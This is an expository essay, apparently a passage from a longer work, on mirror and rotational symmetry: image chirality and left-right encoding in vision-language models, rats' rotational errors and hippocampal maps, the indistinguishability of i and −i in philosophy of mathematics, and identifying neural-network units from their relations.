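*Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) calls a collection of images visually chiral if some images are more likely to occur in it than their mirror images. A hand differs from its mirror image, but photographs of hands need not be visually chiral, since left and right hands turn up about equally often. Photographs of hands holding pencils probably are, because most people are right-handed.

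To measure this, they trained an image-recognition network to distinguish original Instagram photographs of people from flipped copies, then tested it on new Instagram photographs and more varied ones from Flickr. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training photographs | Instagram | Flickr |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shrunk to a standard size | 92% | 57% |
| Cropped at random positions | 80% | 59% |
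| Cropped, with no visible text | 74% | 55% |

The 92% was partly an artefact of JPEG compression. Maps of which regions affected the network's decisions often highlighted the corners of the image, where compression leaves traces. JPEG divides an image into square blocks starting from the top left, so if the blocks don't fit exactly, the leftover strip is on the right, or on the left in a flipped copy.

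Lin and colleagues worked out when a processing step can leave such traces. A step leaves none if flipping an image and then processing it gives the same result as processing it and then flipping it. Cropping at random positions removes the traces of JPEG compression alone. It also removes those of demosaicing alone, in which a camera fills in the colours that each point on its sensor didn't record. But it doesn't remove the traces when a camera does both, as most do. Networks they trained on random noise could tell the original from the flipped noise in exactly the cases they had predicted.

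Writing was the strongest cue in the content of the photographs. Others were the side shirts button on, watches (usually on the left wrist), and the way people hold a phone to photograph themselves in a mirror. A network reached 81% accuracy on a collection of 70,000 faces but only 60% on a different collection. Hair partings may explain some of this accuracy, since about two in three people with a visible parting had it on the same side. The Flickr results were only slightly better than guessing, so, at least in 2020, most of what the networks had learned was about Instagram's photographs of people, not photographs in general.

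### Left and right in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often make mistakes about left and right. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates where three such models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B, get this information. The models divide an image into small patches, and the part that processes the image gives each patch a code for its row and column. Apart from that code, it treats a patch nearly the same way wherever the patch is.

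The researchers left every pixel in place and reversed only the column codes. In a grid with columns 0 to 9, for example, a patch in column 2 gets the code for column 7. Depending on the model, 84.3% to 93.2% of the answers to left-right questions in a standard test were the same as when the image itself was flipped.

These figures need some caution because the questions had only two possible answers, so any disturbance that changed the answer would count as a success. Shifting the columns by half the image's width also changed most answers. But when the researchers shuffled the columns at random, shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects changed the answer 19 to 31 percentage points more often than shuffles that kept that order. So the answer depends partly on the order of the column codes. Reversing the positions in the part of the model that processes language changed at most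 2.8% of the answers that had been right for both the original and the flipped image.

When Cui and colleagues removed the column codes, accuracy on left and right fell to near chance. The codes therefore establish which side is left. Programmers number them from left to right, and training on captioned images links the word "left" with the lower numbers.

Up and down are easier to guess than left and right, because gravity keeps cups on top of tables but nothing similar keeps them on one side of a plate. Cui and colleagues cite a comparison of 14 models in which the capable ones relied on the image for left-right questions but largely on prior expectations for vertical ones.

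### Training on flipped images

Many image classifiers train on randomly flipped copies of their images, since a flipped photograph of a cat still shows a cat and the copies double the data. As Lin and colleagues point out, this assumes that an image and its mirror image are equally likely, and it introduces errors when they aren't.

Randomly flipping pictures does more damage when the captions mention left and right. Suppose someone flips half the copies of a picture captioned "the cup is to the left of the plate" and leaves the caption alone. Half the copies then show the cup on the right, and a model trained on them can't learn which side "left" means. Swapping "left" and "right" in the caption whenever the picture is flipped would avoid this.

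A network trained on flipped images can still learn to tell an image from its mirror image later. Lin and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such networks commonly train on flips and should have no particular sensitivity to them, but theirs still learned to detect flipped Instagram photographs. SchNet couldn't learn to tell a molecule from its mirror image with further training, because its input is the same for both.

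### World, data or description

A chiral molecule is one of two mirror-image forms, called enantiomers, and a chemist can determine which. SchNet describes the molecule by the distances between its atoms, which are the same for both forms. This works quite well for an isolated molecule, because its enantiomers behave identically except for a minute difference due to parity violation. It stops working when the molecule interacts with a protein, which is itself handed and can respond differently to each form.

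AlphaFold 3's description includes handedness, but its training data contain too few D amino acids. Most photographs would look just as plausible mirrored, except for details such as writing and shirt buttons. Randomly flipping the training images removes even this asymmetry, so a model that sees only flipped and unflipped copies in equal numbers has no evidence of which orientation is real.

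## Rats that confuse opposite corners of a rectangular room

An animal that remembers the layout of a place has to match its memory to the place each time it returns, and in a symmetrical room more than one match is possible. In 1986 the psychologist Ken Cheng published experiments in which rats often matched the two the wrong way round.

Cheng and Newcombe, in *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals*, describe a box 120 cm long and 60 cm wide with wood chips on the floor. The corner panels had different textures, and two corners gave off smells. Cheng put seven pellets of sweet cereal at a randomly chosen spot, let the rat eat three of them and took it out of the room. Ninety seconds later he put the rat into a replica of the box, turned to a random angle, with the rest of the food under the chips.

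Each of the three rats often dug in the right place, but each also made a significant number of digs at the spot a half-turn away about the centre of the box. Cheng and Newcombe call this the rotational error. The rats chose the right place somewhat more often, though not significantly so in any one rat. Cheng and Newcombe attribute this small advantage to the rats not having been disoriented during the wait. When Margules and Gallistel disoriented their rats in 1988, the rats dug in the two places about equally often.

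### What the shape of the room allows

Suppose the food is 20 cm from the left-hand short wall and 10 cm from the bottom long wall, at the point (20, 10). A half-turn maps the box onto itself and takes any point (*x*, *y*) to (120 − *x*, 60 − *y*). It therefore takes the food to (100, 50), which is also 20 cm from a short wall and 10 cm from a long one. A rat that remembers only the shape of the box and the food's place in it can fit its memory to the box in two ways, as with the card and the symmetric railway.

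A rectangle also has two mirror symmetries, which would take the food to (20, 50) or (100, 10). These preserve every distance, but they swap left and right. A rat facing the corner nearest the food has a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right. The same is true at the diagonally opposite corner, and the reverse is true at the other two. Cheng and Newcombe point out that a rat must register both the lengths of the walls and which one is on the left, because if it ignored either, it would confuse all four corners. An animal's mistakes are therefore a guide to which relations it has remembered:

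| What the animal remembers | Corners that fit equally well |
| --- | --- |
| Wall lengths, and left from right | The right one and the one opposite |
| Wall lengths only | All four |
| Left from right only | All four |
| Wall lengths, and which short wall is blue | The right one and its neighbour on the same short wall |
| Wall lengths, left from right, and which short wall is blue | The right one |

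The panels and smells in Cheng's box distinguished opposite corners, since a half-turn doesn't preserve them, and rats can learn to use such cues. In another experiment, Cheng left the food in the same corner on every trial, and the rats came to prefer that corner to the opposite one, but they still made rotational errors. In tasks of this kind, more than 80% of rats' errors are at the opposite corner, compared with the third expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong corners.

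Cheng and his colleague Charles Gallistel concluded that a lost rat recovers its bearings with a "geometric module", a process that responds only to the shape of the surroundings. Such a process might serve a wild animal well, because snow cover and scents change but the shape of the land seldom does.

### Toddlers and students

Young children make the same mistake. Hermer and Spelke (1996), in *Modularity and development*, found that disoriented children searched for a hidden object according to the shape of the room and ignored the colour of a wall or the pattern on a box. The children were 18 to 24 months old, according to Cheng and Newcombe, and the room measured 4 feet by 6. *Development and the Geometric Module* argues that inattention can't explain this, because children use such cues when they know which way they are facing, and disoriented children use them in tasks other than finding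 their bearings.

Hermer and Spelke also tested 16 university students, who watched an experimenter hide keys in a corner and then turned round at least ten times with their eyes closed. In an all-white room, their first searches on the first three trials went to the right corner 26 times, to the opposite corner 21 times and to another corner once. Nothing in the room distinguished the right corner from the opposite one, so nobody could have done better than chance between them. When the experimenters covered one short wall with blue cloth, the students chose the right corner 46 times and the opposite one twice.

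Later experiments have weakened the claim that toddlers and rats can't use colour to tell opposite corners apart. *The Neurocognitive Basis of Spatial Reorientation* (Julian, Keinath and colleagues, 2018) reports that children who ignore a coloured wall in a room of 4 by 6 feet use it in a room of 8 by 12. Nardini et al. (2008) found that children of 18 to 24 months used wall colours once the design no longer favoured solutions based on shape. According to Cheng and Newcombe, pigeons trained to find food in a box with distinctive corner panels made almost no mistakes, but they made rotational errors when the experimenters made all the panels the same colour.

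Lee, Austen and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct and combined responses to environmental geometry and features*, tested nine disoriented rats in a box the size of Cheng's, with one striped wall instead of the corner panels. The rats spent more time at the correct corner than at the opposite one, without any training to use the stripes. The middle-ranked rat spent 36% of its time at the correct corner, 24% at the opposite one, 27% at the other corner with the same wall pattern and 13% at the last. The difference between the opposite corners was only just significant, and chicks in the same box relied on its shape alone. The rats also came from a strain with better eyesight than Cheng's rats. The rotational error is therefore a strong tendency, but its strength depends on the species, the room and the cue.

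### A map that turns

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is important for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. One cell might fire near the left end of a box and another near the middle. The firing locations keep the same arrangement from one visit to the next, so neuroscientists speak of a hippocampal map, which can line up with the room in more than one way.

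In 2017 Alexandra Keinath and colleagues recorded place cells in mice that they had disoriented before each trial. The mice looked for food in a rectangle, a square and an isosceles triangle, each with a conspicuous marking on one wall. As Julian and colleagues describe the results, each cell in the rectangle tended to fire in one of two locations, half a turn apart, depending on the trial. Cells had four such locations in the square, a quarter-turn apart, and only one in the triangle. The marking made no difference, and the firing locations of cells recorded at the same time rotated together.

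The triangle is especially informative because a reflection exchanges its two equal sides. If the hippocampal map could fit a room as a mirror image, each cell would have had two firing locations there too. The map apparently rotates but doesn't reflect, probably because it takes its orientation from head-direction cells, each of which fires when the animal faces a particular direction. If one cell's preferred direction is 45 degrees clockwise of another's, it stays so in every room, whereas a reflection would make it 45 degrees anticlockwise.

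Keinath and colleagues then trained mice on Cheng's task in the rectangle. From the map's orientation on each trial, they could predict which of the two corners the mouse would search. A separate team found a similar effect in rats. The rats' head-direction cells often reversed by 180 degrees after the experimenters had disoriented the animal, but kept the same orientation between trials when they had not.

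A follow-up from the same group as Keinath's complicates this. In *Distinct neural mechanisms for heading retrieval and context recognition in the hippocampus*, Gagliardi, Normandin and colleagues (2024) tested mice in two rectangular boxes of the same shape with different markings. The reward was on one diagonal in the first box and on the other diagonal in the second. About 75% of the mice's first digs were on the correct diagonal for the box they were in, so they must have used the markings to recognise the box. But on the first day they didn't use the same markings to tell one end of the box from the other. By the second day they did, and dug at the rewarded corner more often than at the opposite one.

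Even then, most place cells continued to line up with the shape of the box, in one of the two possible orientations. The map's orientation predicted where the mice dug on the second and third days but not on the first. Gagliardi and colleagues suggest that there were too few trials on the first day, or that mice need practice before they can use the map to navigate. A small group of cells did change their firing locations between the two boxes, and their activity predicted which box the mouse was in. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the hippocampus registers only shape. Sutton and Newcombe (2014), in *The hippocampus is not a geometric module*, had already judged a strict module unlikely from behavioural evidence.

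### Finding the way by remembered views

The animals may not need a map. On the view-matching account, an animal remembers what it saw at the food and moves until its present view resembles the remembered one. In a rectangular box, the outlines of the walls look the same from opposite corners, so a view-matching animal would make rotational errors without knowing the shape of the box. It could also overlook a marked wall if the marking changed the image much less than the edges did. According to Gagliardi and colleagues, research on ants and chicks supports this account.

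Evidence from people mostly counts against the suggestion that disoriented animals match brightness contours in flat images. *Young children reorient by computing layout geometry* (Lee and Spelke, 2011) tested this suggestion and found that children got their bearings from extremely subtle features of the room's geometry, which should barely affect such an image. Gagliardi and colleagues cite further studies in which children used a room's geometry regardless of their viewpoint, and in which visually impaired people used it too.

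Lee and colleagues found a different kind of counterevidence when they put some rats in a square box with one striped wall. When the food had been in a striped corner, the rats spent 72% of their time at the two striped corners but didn't prefer the correct one. The stripes are on a rat's left when it faces into one of these corners and on its right when it faces into the other, so an animal that compared whole images should easily tell them apart. These rats seem to have used the stripes only as a sign that food was nearby.

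The match between the hippocampal map and the choice of corner also counts against view matching, because an animal that steers by views doesn't need the map. But the same views could both orient the map and direct the animal, so the two would agree even if the animal doesn't use the map. Recordings alone can't rule this out. Studies of animals with brain damage help, and Julian and colleagues report that they point to a central role for the hippocampus in using the shape of a room to find remembered places.

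### Correspondences that an animal relies on

What the map represents also depends on whether the rat uses it. The firing of place cells matches the layout of the box, but it could match many other things too, just as a subway map might match some of its reader's neurons. To narrow this down, the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that an isomorphism can help determine content only if the system uses it, so the system must be able to use the internal relations involved.

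The relevant relation among place cells is how they fire together. *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity* (2021), a review of a later book by Shea, sets out the claim that this pattern varies systematically with the distances and directions between the places the cells stand for, and that rats use it to navigate efficiently.

Suppose a rat plans its route by letting activity spread from the cell for its present location to the cell for the food, then follows the shortest chain of cells. This gets it to the food quickly only because cells that readily activate each other stand for neighbouring places, so that correspondence explains the rat's success. The positions of the same cells in the brain tissue might happen to match the layout of a village in Wales, but the cells don't represent the village, because nothing the rat does depends on that match.

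If the rat only matches what it sees to remembered views, the correspondence between its place cells and the box plays no more part in its behavior, at least in this task, than the correspondence between those cells and the village.

If the rat does use its map, Shea's condition rules out the village but not the half-turned reading. A half-turned map preserves every distance between places and every left and right turn. A rat exploring an empty box with it will avoid the walls and take the shortest way between two corners as well as it would with the original map. This success relies on relations that both readings share, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The map's orientation affects the rat's success only when something good is at one end of the box and not at the other.

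### Whether the rat's map is false

Suppose a place cell fired at the corner where the rat ate. After the wait, the same cell fires at the opposite corner, 134 cm away, and the rat digs there. We could say the cell still represents the corner where the rat ate, in which case the map is false, because it places the rat at the food when the rat is at the other end of the box. Or we could say the cell only ever represented "a corner with the long wall on the left", in which case the map is true but doesn't distinguish the two corners, and the rat chose the wrong one by chance.

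The recordings rule out one version of the second description, in which the map is spread over both alignments at once. On any one trial the cells share a single alignment, which usually predicts where the animal digs. The orientation could still be unsettled, but only in the sense that neither alignment is the correct one.

That description seems right for Keinath's mice when they were looking for food with no rewarded corner to remember. Each cell fired sometimes at one place and sometimes at the opposite one, and the mice did equally well either way. The cells resemble the dots on the clerk's card, which nothing had ever connected with Ashby rather than Denham.

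Cheng's rats had eaten at one particular spot a minute and a half earlier. Their memory came from that spot and would have led them back to it if the map had kept its alignment during the wait, so it is natural to call the turned map false. The causal link between the spot and the memory picks out the correct alignment here, as with the surveyor who began at Ashby. The rats' successes don't pick it out, because thoroughly disoriented rats dug at the right place only about as often as at the opposite one. Someone who held strictly to Shea's condition could say that such a rat remembers the food as being at one of two places, and that the map is accurate on every trial.

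This reply does not work for the mice that Gagliardi and colleagues tested on the third day. By then the mice were digging at the rewarded corner more often than at the opposite one, and the map's orientation predicted which of the two they chose. If the map was guiding them, their success now depended on which way it was oriented. In that case, a map rotated by 180 degrees was a mistake by Shea's standard too, although the same firing pattern on the first day might not have been.

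## The two square roots of −1

A rat that has eaten at one end of a box has a connection with that end that it lacks with the other. Nobody can have that kind of connection with a number, because numbers have no location and don't cause anything. So if a number system has a symmetry, no past event or physical reference point can settle which element is which. The complex numbers have an exact symmetry of this kind.

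No real number has −1 as its square. Mathematicians therefore add a number *i* with *i*² = −1 and get the complex numbers, which have the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are real. But (−*i*)² is also −1. The equation *x*² = −1 has exactly two solutions, which people call *i* and −*i*. It is hard to say what makes "*i*" the name of one rather than the other.

### Swapping the roots

The square of 1 + 2*i* is 1 + 4*i* + 4*i*², which comes to −3 + 4*i*. The square of 1 − 2*i* is −3 − 4*i*, which is the same answer with *i* and −*i* exchanged. The general rules for adding and multiplying show why:

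(*a* + *bi*) + (*c* + *di*) = (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*)*i*

(*a* + *bi*)(*c* + *di*) = (*ac* − *bd*) + (*ad* + *bc*)*i*

Reversing the signs of *b* and *d* leaves *a* + *c* and *ac* − *bd* unchanged and reverses the signs of *b* + *d* and *ad* + *bc*. So swapping before adding or multiplying gives the same result as swapping afterwards. Mathematicians call this swap complex conjugation.

It is the only nontrivial automorphism that leaves every real number in place. Suppose *f* is such an automorphism. Since it preserves products, *f*(*i*)² = *f*(*i*²) = *f*(−1) = −1, so *f*(*i*) must be *i* or −*i*. Since it also preserves sums, *f*(*a* + *bi*) = *a* + *b f*(*i*), which settles where everything else goes. The first option moves nothing and the second is conjugation. (If the real numbers may move too, standard set theory implies that there are infinitely many other automorphisms. Even those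 can only send *i* to itself or to −*i*, because −1 has to stay where it is.)

Every polynomial equation with real coefficients that has *i* as a solution also has −*i* as a solution, because conjugation leaves the coefficients unchanged and exchanges *i* and −*i*. For example, *x*³ − 2*x*² + *x* − 2 = 0 has the solutions 2, *i* and −*i*. Likewise, any description that uses only sums, products, real numbers and words like "not", "every" and "some" fits both *i* and −*i* or neither. The equation *x* − *i* = 0 has only one solution, but *i* is one of its coefficients.

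A description can distinguish the two square roots of 2, because √2 is the square of a real number, about 1.189, and −√2 is not. This test fails for *i* and −*i* because every complex number is the square of some complex number. Neither *i* nor −*i* is positive in the ordinary sense, because the product of two positive numbers is positive and each root multiplied by itself gives −1, although people sometimes call *i* the positive square root of −1.

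One can break the tie by adding a relation. Some textbooks define complex numbers as pairs of real numbers, so that *a* + *bi* is the pair (*a*, *b*). Then *i* is (0, 1) and −*i* is (0, −1), and they differ because 1 is positive and −1 is not. But the arithmetic of complex numbers does not depend on this difference. Another textbook could take *i* to be (0, −1), keep the same rules for adding and multiplying pairs, and have all the same theorems. The usual diagram, which puts *i* above 0 and −*i* below it, would work equally well with the two swapped.

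### Frege's requirement

Gottlob Frege, who tried to derive arithmetic from logic, wrote in 1884 that one geometrical point, considered by itself, cannot be distinguished from any other, but that each number has its own peculiarities. The philosopher Robert Brandom pointed out in the 1990s that the claim about numbers is false of *i* and −*i*.

The mistake matters because Frege thought that numbers are particular objects. He held that before using an expression like "the square root of −1", a mathematician has to show that exactly one thing fits the description, and he warned that the concept "square root of −1" doesn't entitle anyone to put "the" in front of it. The symmetry shows that no other description in terms of arithmetic and the real numbers picks out just one of the two roots either. By Frege's standard, nobody has ever properly introduced "*i*" as a name. He also held that a sentence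 containing a name without a reference is neither true nor false, so "*i* is not −*i*" would not be true.

That is hard to accept, because the sentence has a short proof. If *i* equalled −*i*, then 2*i* would be 0, so *i* would be 0 and its square could not be −1.

Frege could say that complex numbers are particular objects that do differ, such as pairs, but he would then need a reason for choosing those objects. In 1965 Paul Benacerraf argued that no such reason exists even for the whole numbers. One way of building them out of sets makes 2 the set {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set, and another makes it {{∅}}, but arithmetic is the same either way. Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not objects, and that to be the number 3 is just to come after 2 and 1, and before 4, 5 and so on.

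### Positions with the same relations

Stewart Shapiro developed this idea in 1997 into a view called ante rem structuralism. On this view, a structure is like a universal, such as redness, and exists whether or not anything has it. Numbers are objects after all, because they are places in a structure, and their nature consists in their relations to the other places. According to the post *What i and -i could not be*, the view appeals partly because it lets mathematical theorems be literally true, which some rival views deny.

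The whole numbers suit this view well because their structure is rigid. Only 0 has no number before it, only 1 comes immediately after 0, and so on. The complex numbers fit it less well. In a 1999 review of Shapiro's book, John Burgess complained that nothing in the structuralist's picture distinguishes *i* from −*i*. Jukka Keränen argued in 2001 that a structuralist has to say what makes each mathematical object itself and not another. If the answer is its relations to the other places, then places with the same relations are the same place, and *i* = −*i*. By the same reasoning, the plane of school geometry would have only one point, because sliding the plane can carry any point to any other. Wigglesworth (2018) calls this the problem of non-rigid structures and says that it threatens several versions of structuralism.

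James Ladyman replied in 2005 that two things can differ by a relation even if no property distinguishes them. For example, *i* and −*i* add up to 0, but *i* added to itself does not. In general, two things are distinct if one has a relation to the other that nothing has to itself. The termini of the symmetric railway pass this test too, since Ashby is 7 km from Denham and no station is 7 km from itself.

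Jeffrey Ketland objected that "*x* + *y* = 0" contains an identity sign, so it already uses the notion it is supposed to explain. This doesn't seem decisive, because one can state the relation without the sign, by saying that *x* and *y* have a sum that gives itself when added to itself. The two roots have this relation to each other because they sum to 0, and 0 added to itself gives 0. But *i* doesn't have it to itself, because *i* added to itself gives 2*i*, and 2*i* added to itself gives 4*i*.

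A more serious difficulty is that Ladyman's test doesn't work in every case. A graph with two vertices and no edge between them has no relation that could make the vertices distinct, yet graph theorists still count two. Ladyman and Hannes Leitgeb discussed such graphs in 2008 and concluded that the difference between two places in a structure needs no explanation beyond the structure itself.

Shapiro similarly argues in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism* that nothing requires mathematical objects to be distinguishable, and that ordinary mathematics presupposes identity. Calling "the next number" a function, for instance, already assumes that each number has just one next number. So the structuralist can simply say that there are two square roots of −1, as the standard axioms imply. Normand (2018), in *Criteria of identity and the hermeneutic goal of ante rem structuralism*,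 objects to this appeal to mathematical practice on the grounds that the identity problem challenges the structuralist's claim that numbers are places in universals.

If Ladyman or Shapiro is right, "*i* is not −*i*" is true, since there are two roots and −*i* is whichever one *i* isn't. But neither reply explains how the name "*i*" came to refer to one root rather than the other. Similarly, knowing that the railway has two termini doesn't tell us which one the left-hand dot on the card stands for.

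### Letting i be one of them

Mathematicians often use a letter for something they haven't identified. For example, let *p* be a prime between 20 and 30. Then *p* is odd and *p* + 1 is divisible by 6, because both statements are true of 23 and 29, the only candidates. It doesn't follow that *p* + 1 is divisible by 5, which is true for 29 but not for 23. Logicians call such a letter a parameter. It stands for the same thing throughout the argument, but the reasoner may use only what is true of every candidate.

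Shapiro (2012), in *An "i" for an i*, proposes that mathematicians noticed that −1 has a square root among the complex numbers, let *i* be one, and carried on. Leng's *An 'i' for an i, a truth for a truth* explains Shapiro's model for this, an example from the linguist Craige Roberts. Someone remembers a chess set that came with an extra pawn and says, "I never needed the extra pawn". The remark makes sense even though the set had nine white pawns and no particular one was the extra.

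On this view, "*i* is not −*i*" is as safe as "*p* is odd". Whichever root *i* is, −*i* is the other one.

A parameter is normally temporary, and the proposal has to deal with this. The letter *p* is used only in the proof and doesn't appear in the theorem, but *i* appears throughout theorems about complex numbers, and mathematicians have kept it for centuries. Shapiro therefore prefers a rule of inference that goes directly from "there is a square root of −1" to "*i* is a square root of −1", without treating the second statement as a temporary assumption.

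"*x* is odd" is neither true nor false until *x* has a value, and if "*i*" is like *x*, the same goes for "*i*² = −1". Something has to assign a root to "*i*" to make the sentence true, but the two possible assignments are as hard to distinguish as the roots are. If we call one of them *A*, then "*A*" is another parameter that needs a value. Shapiro accepts that the account is circular and thinks this is harmless. It does seem harmless as a description of how to reason with "*i*", but not as an account of what makes particular sentences about *i* true.

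Leng, who defends fictionalism, argues that structuralism has no advantage over it in taking mathematical statements at face value. Fictionalists hold that mathematicians work out what would follow if there were objects that satisfied their axioms, whether or not there are any. Critics complain that this reads an unspoken preface into mathematics, something like "suppose that these are any objects that satisfy the following axioms". Structuralists claim to take the statements as they stand. But mathematicians don't say "let *i* be either root" before every theorem, so Shapiro is adding an unspoken preface too. His preface removes the assumption that there is only one candidate, while the fictionalist's removes the assumption that there are any.

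That seems right about the face-value argument, though Shapiro has a special reason for his preface. Complex arithmetic has two equally good candidates for *i*, whereas the whole numbers have only one candidate for 2.

### Both roots, or one that nobody can identify

On Hartry Field's approach, "*i*" refers partially to both roots, so there is no need to pick an assignment. Field introduced partial reference in 1973 for terms like Newton's "mass", which corresponds to two quantities that relativity separates. A sentence containing such a term is true if it is true whichever of its partial referents the term stands for, and false if it is false for all of them. "*i*² = −1" is true because it is true of both roots.

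In the sentence "*i* is not −*i*", both "*i*" and "−*i*" refer partially to both roots. If we could choose a root for each term separately, we could choose the same one twice, which would make the sentence false. But "−*i*" means the additive inverse of whatever "*i*" stands for, so choosing a root for "*i*" also determines the root for "−*i*", and the sentence is true on either choice.

If a sentence about *i* is true exactly when it holds on every acceptable choice of *i*, truth works differently, because an "or" sentence can be true when neither of its parts is. Suppose complex numbers are pairs, and either (0, 1) or (0, −1) could equally well be *i*. Then "*i* is (0, 1) or *i* is (0, −1)" is true, because one part or the other holds on each choice. Neither part is true, because neither holds on both choices.

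Kit Fine proposed a different kind of referent, an arbitrary object that has only the properties its possible values share. Here it would be an arbitrary square root of −1, alongside the two ordinary ones. But if that object is a square root of −1, then a quadratic equation has three solutions, which is impossible. Fine would have to say that people who count two are counting only the ordinary roots. Breckenridge and Magidor, in *Arbitrary Reference*, also object that Fine's view gives up classical logic, because it implies that "an arbitrary number is even" is neither true nor false.

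Breckenridge and Magidor think that the letter refers to an ordinary thing, and that nobody can know which. If Jill says "let Pierre be an arbitrary Frenchman", then "Pierre" refers to some actual Frenchman, but nothing she thinks or does determines who he is. Two possible worlds could be exactly alike except that in one she is referring to Jacques Chirac and in the other to Nicolas Sarkozy. Breckenridge and Magidor admit that this conflicts with the widespread belief that facts about meaning depend entirely on facts about use, and they call this probably the most compelling objection to their view. They think the belief is false, and compare the situation to a coin toss whose outcome isn't determined by the present state of the world. They argue that since we don't find it mysterious that we can't know how the coin will land, we shouldn't find it mysterious that we can't know who Pierre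 is.

On their account, when we prove something about an arbitrary triangle, not knowing which triangle we are referring to lets us conclude that the result is true of all triangles. Because we didn't know which one it was, we couldn't have relied on any of its special features.

Breckenridge and Magidor apply this to the square roots of −1. They think it unattractive to say that mathematicians failed to name either root, since so many true statements contain the name "*i*". On their view, "*i*" refers arbitrarily to one of the roots, and "*i* is not −*i*" is true in the ordinary way, because the two roots are distinct.

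The argument for arbitrary reference is that it explains several things at once, so objections to its other uses also weaken the case for *i*. Haze (2015), in *A Counterexample to the Breckenridge-Magidor Account of Instantial Reasoning*, considers objects that nobody has referred to. There must be many, so let *O* be one. If "*O*" really referred to one of them, somebody would now have referred to it, and the sentence "nobody has referred to *O*" would be false. But that sentence seems to follow directly from our stipulation. The counterexample doesn't apply to the square roots, since nobody introduces *i* as an unmentioned number, but it suggests that letters in proofs don't generally refer in the way Breckenridge and Magidor think.

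Breckenridge has since come to agree that the joint account of these letters can't be right. In *Existential Instantiation, Arbitrary Reference and Supposition*, Breckenridge argues that someone who says "let *a* be one of them" refers to something that is only supposedly one of them.

### Two mathematicians

Suppose Ana and Ben independently extend the real numbers by adding a square root of −1. Ana calls hers *i* and Ben calls his *j*. Every theorem of Ana's matches one of Ben's if they read *i* as *j*, and the theorems match equally well if they read *i* as −*j*. Ana and Ben therefore can't tell from comparing their theorems whether they chose the same root.

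| View | "*i* is not −*i*" | "Ana's *i* is Ben's *j*" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frege's requirement | Not true, as "*i*" has no reference | Not true, for the same reason |
| Places with the same relations are identical | False | True, as there is only one root |
| Ladyman's relational difference | True | No answer |
| Shapiro's parameter | True whichever root *i* is | Open until they stipulate an answer |
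| Field's partial reference | True | Neither true nor false |
| Breckenridge and Magidor's arbitrary reference | True | True or false, but nobody can know which |

The first sentence rules out two of the views. The others agree about it and about every theorem in the subject, so they differ only on questions like the second one. Shapiro's answer follows from the rules for parameters. If Ana lets *p* be a prime between 20 and 30 and Ben lets *q* be one, neither of them can show that *p* = *q* or that *p* ≠ *q*. Field's answer is similar, because nothing links Ana's choice with Ben's. If Ben had learned the subject from Ana and meant by *j* whatever she meant by *i*, their choices would be linked and the second sentence would be true.

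Breckenridge and Magidor think the term "ordered pair" may also refer arbitrarily. A community can fix the reference once, and later speakers inherit it. A different community might use the term to refer to something else, but Breckenridge and Magidor don't find this very worrying.

It is harder to say what Ana and Ben don't know. Breckenridge and Magidor allow that an omniscient being could tell us who Pierre is, for example "Jacques Chirac". If the clerk with the railway card had said "let the left-hand dot be one of the termini", the being could tell him "Ashby". But if it wanted to tell Ana which root she was referring to, the only words for it that she could understand would be "*i*" or some description that starts from *i*. The being could give her an informative answer if complex numbers are particular sets, by naming the set, but not if they are places in a structure.

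So the claim that there is an unknowable fact about *i* fits poorly with structuralism. It fits better with the view that numbers are sets, and Breckenridge and Magidor suggest using arbitrary reference to solve Benacerraf's problem in that way. But if that solution works, the problem that led to structuralism is gone too. For someone who thinks that a complex number has nothing to it beyond its place in a structure, Field's answer or Shapiro's is more plausible. Ana and Ben then have nothing to find out, and they can agree that *i* = *j* and print one textbook.

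Doherty and Dewhurst (2022), in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, compare the problem of *i* and −*i* with one about computers. Suppose an electronic component gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high voltage means 1, its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. If high voltage means 0, its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR. The component's behaviour fits both descriptions, but if someone wires it to a lamp or a lock, what it does there may favour one of them.

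Physicists often describe a wave that oscillates in time with the expression e^(−*iωt*), while electrical engineers, who use *j* for the square root of −1, write e^(*jωt*). Replacing *i* with −*j* converts a formula from the physicists' convention to the engineers'. Both formulas describe the same wave, which connects the two notations, but this doesn't show that the physicists' *i* and the engineers' *j* are different numbers, because either group could have chosen the other sign for the exponent while keeping the same root of −1.

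## Identifying a network's units from their relations alone

Nothing in arithmetic distinguishes *i* from −*i*, because the two have the same relations to every real number. The units of a neural network may be easier to tell apart by their relations. A network that recognises handwritten digits has one output unit for each digit, and each unit might have a unique pattern of similarities to the other nine. Someone given the ten units in random order, without labels, could then work out which was which.

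In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) tried to identify a network's units from their relations alone. The motivation comes from the study of consciousness. The same string of bits can be an image or a sound, depending on the program that opens it. Lässig argues that a brain state can't be ambiguous in this way, because an experience of a red square can't equally be an experience of a green one. If brain states alone determine what people experience, as some philosophers hold, then something inside the brain must fix which experience a state produces. Lässig suggests that the relations among neurons do this, and uses small networks to test how much can be identified from such relations.

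### Ten shuffled digits

Lässig trained the networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each network has 784 input units, one per pixel, followed by two hidden layers of 50 units and ten output units. Each output unit has 50 weights, which determine how much each unit in the last hidden layer raises or lowers its value. Lässig measured the similarity of two output units by the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights. The cosine is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, 0 when the lists are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The ten output units have 45 such similarities, one for each pair.

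Lässig built a reference matrix by averaging the similarities between units in five networks whose units had known digits, then shuffled the output units of ten new networks. For each new network, a program tried all 3,628,800 (10!) ways of assigning the ten digits to the ten units and kept the one that came closest to the reference, measured by squared differences as in the label-free matching of colours. Because the search covered every possibility, any mistakes came from the networks' similarities.

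Such a search soon becomes impractical, as it did for the 93 colours. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) worked on larger matching problems of this kind in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, and report that even commercial software can fail with fewer than 30 items.

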